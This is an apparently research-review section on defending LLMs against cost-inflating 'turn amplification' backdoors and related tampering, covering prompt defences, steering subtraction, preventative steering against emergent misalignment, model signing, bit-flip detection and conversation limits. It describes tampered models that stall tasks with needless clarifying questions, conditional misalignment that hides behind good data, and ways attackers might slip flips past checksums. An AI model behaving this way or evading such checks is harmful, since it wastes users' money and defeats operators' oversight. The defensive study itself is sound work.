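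Coalson and colleagues tried two defences on Llama3-8B, using Alpaca requests and the cooperative simulated user. One was a system message that told the model to answer fully and directly, and to ask clarifying questions only when necessary. The other was few-shot prompting, which placed five requests with direct answers before every conversation. The table gives the average number of turns.

| Change to the model or its input | No defence | Defensive system message | Few-shot examples |
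|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Prefilled opening | 3.3 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| System message telling it to ask | 8.5 | not tested | 1.8 |
| Steering | 8.5 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| 25 bit flips | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The defensive system message failed completely against steering and LoRA but worked fairly well against the bit flips. Assuming again that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, it reduced the cost of a conversation with the bit-flipped model by 56%, to about the cost of a conversation with the unmodified model without a defence.

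Few-shot prompting shortened conversations by 23.5% for steering and 16.7% for LoRA, but it is a bad way to save money. On ordinary requests to the unmodified model, it multiplied input tokens by 58 and output tokens by 2.7, making a conversation about 4.5 times as expensive. Steered conversations cost 64% more than they did without the defence. Caching would reduce the cost of rereading the examples, but not the cost of the steered model's output, which grew by a third.

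The examples almost cancelled the effect of the system message that told the model to ask questions. Prompt text can evidently outweigh other prompt text, but it does much less to counter an added vector or a thorough change to the weights. Prompt-based defences weakened SteerEdit's backdoor more, but they also left much of its effect in place.

Coalson and colleagues chose these defences because they need no access to the model's internals and so could apply to all three kinds of attack. They call the defences preliminary. The results cover two prompts on one model, and the team did not test weight checks or conversation limits.

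### Subtracting a direction

If adding a direction makes a behaviour more likely, subtracting it may make the behaviour less likely. Marchyok and colleagues had trained vectors to increase leaks of personal data from GPT-Neo. To test the reverse, they subtracted these vectors at every layer and counted the distinct items from the training emails that they could still extract.

| Data type | Free sampling, TREC | Free sampling, Enron | Chosen words, TREC | Chosen words, Enron |
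|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 716 → 677 | 2,428 → 2,174 | 741 → 627 | 2,363 → 0 |
| Phone numbers | 135 → 124 | 1,957 → 1,767 | 137 → 45 | 2,040 → 0 |
| Names | 4,017 → 3,090 | 21,651 → 18,089 | 4,399 → 1,951 | 21,884 → 366 |

The counts fell in all 12 cases, but the last column is misleading because subtraction degraded the model's text there, and nonsense text can't leak much. In the other nine cases, Marchyok and colleagues found that the text stayed good, and they report 1.08 to 5 times less leakage, though the counts in the table give 1.06 to 3.0. With free sampling, the model still leaked at least three-quarters of the items.

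Some of the reduction may also come from general disruption of the model. With the chosen words and the TREC emails, subtracting the vectors cut the number of names from 4,399 to 1,951, but adding them also cut it, to 4,193. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect is specific to personal data. Differentially private fine-tuning, which limits how much any one training example can influence a model, gives a formal guarantee that subtraction lacks. However, Marchyok and colleagues found that this kind of fine-tuning made the model substantially less useful.

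*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) provides a more direct test than memorised emails, which are a by-product of training, because it studies a behaviour that fine-tuning has installed. It describes steering a misaligned version of Gemma3-4B with vectors computed from the difference between its activations and the original model's. The best misalignment score with steering was 50.36. Further fine-tuning on good answers brought the score down to 40.79, but neither method removed the harmful behaviour.

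Steering against one behaviour can also change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering for each of 67 behaviours affected the rest in three open models. Side effects were common, and often steering for one behaviour changed a second but not the reverse. They were also largely predictable from the unsteered model's activations, so an operator could check for likely problems in advance. In tests on two Gemma 2 models, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found no steering method that beat a plain prompt on both effectiveness and side effects. However, a plain prompt has already failed for turn amplification.

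A defender can write the correction into the weights instead. The method in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) subtracts a direction from the weights. It suppressed unwanted traits more than steering did in all six tests. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed within a point of the original model's in five tests and fell by 5.9 points in the other.

Such a correction may stop working after later training. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that steering edits stayed in the weights of five models after ordinary fine-tuning, but that the behaviour sometimes reverted, more so when the training data opposed it more strongly. An operator should therefore retest a corrected model after every fine-tune. The same result gives some support to the argument that training on direct answers would weaken turn amplification, but it also suggests that the altered weights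 could remain even if the questions stopped.

All of these corrections require white-box access. The defender also has to name the behaviour and find a direction for it in this particular model, using either the model's original version or examples of the behaviour. But Wang and colleagues found that vectors trained for the same task with different random seeds had low cosine similarities. A defender's vector for clarifying questions might therefore point in quite a different direction from the one a tampered fine-tune uses, and correcting with it might not be enough. Coalson and colleagues report no attempt to subtract their vectors from the fine-tuned models.

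### Steering during training

A developer who controls the fine-tuning can try to prevent the model from learning the behaviour. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering, which adds the unwanted direction during training and removes it afterwards. They used persona vectors, which are difference-in-means directions for character traits such as "evil".

A developer can counter a trait shift during fine-tuning by steering the model towards the unwanted trait while it trains. Suppose the model fits the training examples best when its activations have a component of 5 along the trait's direction r. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply that component. If the developer adds 5r to the activations throughout training, the component is already present, so gradient descent changes the weights little in that direction. When the developer removes 5r after training,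 the component returns to about zero.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this independently on Qwen2.5-7B. They computed the "evil" vector from replies written under evil and helpful system prompts, then fine-tuned the model on insecure code or on bad legal, medical or security advice. Using the vector reduced the rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 4–26% to 0.1–1.8%, an average reduction of 96.6%. Each rate comes from a single training run.

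The method failed with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With a weak evil vector, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with a stronger one it fell to 38%.

Kaczér and colleagues preferred to mix some ordinary examples into the training data. They chose examples that an aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals. Adding 5% of such data reduced misalignment by about 94% and still let the model learn its intended task. In the reinforcement learning test, randomly chosen ordinary examples did not reduce accuracy either.

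However, mixing in good data can hide a problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, a version of GPT-4o trained on ordinary chat mixed with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chat examples also misbehaved when the prompt contained code-related cues.

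Concept ablation fine-tuning takes the opposite approach and removes the unwanted directions from the residual stream during training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) explains that someone must first compare activations before and after a fine-tune and decide which differences represent the unwanted concept. Nadaf prevented emergent misalignment in a similar way, but his model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data.

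These methods suit a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, or a developer with data of uncertain quality. They can't help someone who downloads a model that a supplier has already altered. They also depend on guessing the right trait. For example, an "evil" vector would probably do little about dialogues in which a friendly assistant never finishes the task.

### What a signature proves

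An operator can at least make sure that a downloaded model is the one its publisher released. Model signing does this in three steps:

1. The publisher runs each model file through a hash function, which produces a short string called a digest. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different digest, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same one.
2. The publisher signs the list of digests with a private key.
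3. The user computes the digests again from the downloaded files and checks the signature against the publisher's public key or verified identity.

If everything matches, the files are the ones the publisher signed. A digest without a signature is weaker evidence, because an intruder who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the digest posted next to it.

Tools for this are already in use. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces version 1.0 of a program that signs models and checks each signature against a claimed identity. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has made the signature format a common standard, OpenSSF Model Signing. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

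Signing would stop an outsider from replacing a trusted publisher's model with a tampered copy, provided users check the signature. It does not show that the publisher's own model is sound. Google (2025) acknowledges that the training infrastructure must be trustworthy and uncompromised. In the supply-chain attack that Coalson and colleagues describe, the supplier would sign the altered model and every check would succeed. The signature would only help identify who was responsible. Nobody can see malicious behaviour just by looking at a file of weights, as OpenSSF (2026) points out, so a signed model from an unfamiliar supplier still needs the kinds of inspection described in the previous section.

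A signature also covers only one version of a model. Fine-tuning, merging or quantising the model creates a new file, and whoever made the change has to sign it. Google therefore recommends checking signatures when someone uploads a model to a public hub, when an operator selects it for use, and when a developer uses it in another training run.

Industry bodies have published guidance on keeping such records. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards organisation OASIS, approved *Signing ML Artifacts* in September 2025. It aims to make records about models tamper-proof. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies a system designed for photographs and video to datasets, software and models, and covers fine-tuning and new versions. These records can help an operator trace where a shift came from, as long as each party in the chain kept them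 honestly.

Like any check on a file, a signature can't reveal later bit flips in memory or steering by the host.

### Checking the weights in memory

To catch bit flips, an operator can compute a digest of the weights in memory and compare it with the original. *BridgeHammer* (2026), which demonstrates Rowhammer attacks on machines whose main processor and graphics processor share memory, reports that this check took 111 milliseconds for a small image model with 14.3 mebibytes of weights and 206 milliseconds for one with 24.3. The time grows in proportion to the size of the model, so at that speed the 16 gigabytes of Llama3-8B would take about two minutes. A faster processor would shorten this, but a full digest is better suited to occasional checks than to a check before every reply.

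Storing check data also takes memory. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calculates that one check byte for every eight bytes of weights would add about 0.9 gigabytes to a 7-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights. Protecting only the most sensitive 3 to 5% of weights would take less memory, but a defender would have to know which weights matter for a given attack.

RADAR, an older method, stores a very short checksum for each group of weights. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) found that RADAR on an NVIDIA H200 added 4% to the time Qwen2.5-7B took to read a prompt and 123% to the time it took to generate each token. Short checksums are also easier to evade than a full digest. In three models, Liu and Chen could reproduce a destructive one-bit fault without detection by flipping a second bit in the same group.

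#### Using the model to test itself

Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, run a fixed test input through the model and compare the last layer's output with a stored copy, instead of reading every weight separately. Because the input never changes, any difference means that something in the computation has changed. They recommend a 200-token test input and tested the method on ten models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

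| Length of test input | Random single flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 65.8–96.7% | 0.5–0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

The running times assume a check after every prompt and replies of up to 200 tokens. Tahmasivand and colleagues give the detection rate as more than 94%, but it was lower for five of the ten models at the recommended length. Most of the missed flips were in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the model predicted text, so the lower rates matter less than they seem to.

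They also tested the method against PrisonBreak and one other attack that removes refusals, with 5, 10, 20 and 25 flips, and detected every attack. This is the most relevant evidence for turn amplification, which also needed 25 carefully chosen flips, but it comes from one 3-billion-parameter model. An attacker who knows the test input might look for flips that leave its result unchanged, so an operator should keep the input secret and change it periodically. The stored result also has to come from the same hardware and software as the results compared with it, because rounding differs between systems.

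Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that checks every few minutes could be enough because Rowhammer attacks are slow. They note that finding vulnerable bits in ECC memory may take days. But once an attacker has found suitable bits, flipping them could be much faster. Periodic checks limit how long a corrupted model can run, but they don't guarantee that every reply came from a clean one.

#### Reloading and repair

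Reloading the model from a verified file removes any bit flips in its weights but not the weakness in the memory, so the attacker may be able to repeat the attack. Reloading can also be slow for large models. LM-Fix instead stores extra data equal to 1.9 to 5% of the model's memory, from which it can restore up to 50 damaged weights per layer. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that this is more than 100 times as fast as a full reload.

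*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) uses a clean copy of the model to find damaged weights. It runs both versions on the same text, finds the layer where their activations begin to differ, and compares only the weights in that part of the model. For a 16-layer model, this took about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion. Replacing the damaged weights restored the original accuracy in every case.

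They also have a method for operators without a clean copy. It slightly strengthens or weakens each layer's contribution and looks for a layer where this has an unusually large effect on the model's errors. Switching off the damaged layer in Llama 3.2 3B raised accuracy on a general knowledge test from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the fault. But the bit flips in that test had almost destroyed the model. The turn amplification flips lowered mathematics accuracy by less than ten points, so they might not stand out in the same way.

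#### Making flips less effective

Liu and Chen's own defence makes each flip do less damage. Some entries in a model's activations are much larger than the rest, and a corrupted weight that multiplies one of them has an unusually large effect. They rotate the activations with a matrix Q to spread out these large entries, and rotate the weights to match:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

Q multiplied by its transpose Qᵀ is the identity matrix, so the two rotations cancel and the output stays the same apart from rounding. Without protection, between 2 and 18 chosen flips ruined each of eight models. With the rotation, six of the eight survived 100 flips, even though the researchers searched for new flips in each protected model. Reading a prompt took 5 to 14% longer, and generating a token 0.5 to 10% longer.

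The experiment measured how much a model's ability to predict text collapsed. Turn amplification leaves that ability mostly intact, and an attacker would instead search for flips that encourage questions. Rotation may make that search harder too, but Liu and Chen did not test this.

An operator can combine these checks with ECC, which repairs most single flips but does not provide complete protection. *BlockJack* (2026) also recommends monitoring how many errors ECC corrects, since a sudden rise may signal an attack, and serving customers who don't trust one another from separate copies of the model. It describes an attack on the key-value cache, where a server keeps intermediate results from ongoing conversations. Checks on the weights do not cover that memory.

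### Limits on turns and spending

Coalson and colleagues list several existing defences against attacks that raise running costs, such as caps on reply length and detectors for strange output. These apply to one reply at a time. On mathematics problems, steered Llama3-8B wrote about 115 tokens per reply, compared with 178 for the unmodified model, so a length cap would not have stopped it.

A limit on the whole conversation is a more natural response. Coalson and colleagues did not test one, but in the earlier example of 100 tokens per turn, stopping after three turns instead of nine cuts the tokens read from 4,500 to 600. A limit on spending works similarly and also covers unusually long replies. Neither limit gives the user an answer, and both could interrupt people who have good reasons for a long conversation.

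A completion monitor could be more selective. After each reply, a second model would judge whether the first had finished the task, as Qwen2.5-32B did in the turn amplification experiments. If several replies went by without progress, the service could pass the conversation to a clean copy of the model. The steering experiments suggest this would work, because steered models usually went back to answering once the steering stopped. But if fine-tuning or bit flips caused the problem, the service has to switch to a different copy of the weights.

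Monitoring every conversation would take a lot of compute, since the second model has to reread the text at each turn. An operator could instead monitor a small random sample, because an unconditional shift affects ordinary traffic and should soon show up in the sample. Tracking the average number of turns takes even less compute, but that average also changes when users bring harder tasks. Coalson and colleagues did not test any of these methods as a defence, and it is not yet clear how many false alarms the methods would produce with real users.

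A dishonest host has no reason to apply such limits, so the customer would have to apply them, for example in the application that sends requests to the hosted model.

### Defences for each point of access

| Who alters the model | Most useful defences | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever runs it | Turn and spending limits set by the customer | Not tested; a defensive system message failed against steering |
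| Whoever supplies its weights | Signatures from a trusted publisher, inspection before use, turn monitoring | Signatures expose substituted files but not a dishonest publisher; monitoring not tested |
| Whoever can disturb its memory | ECC, separate hardware for each customer, weight checks, reloading | Weight checks caught every tested attack on refusal in one model; not tested on turn amplification |
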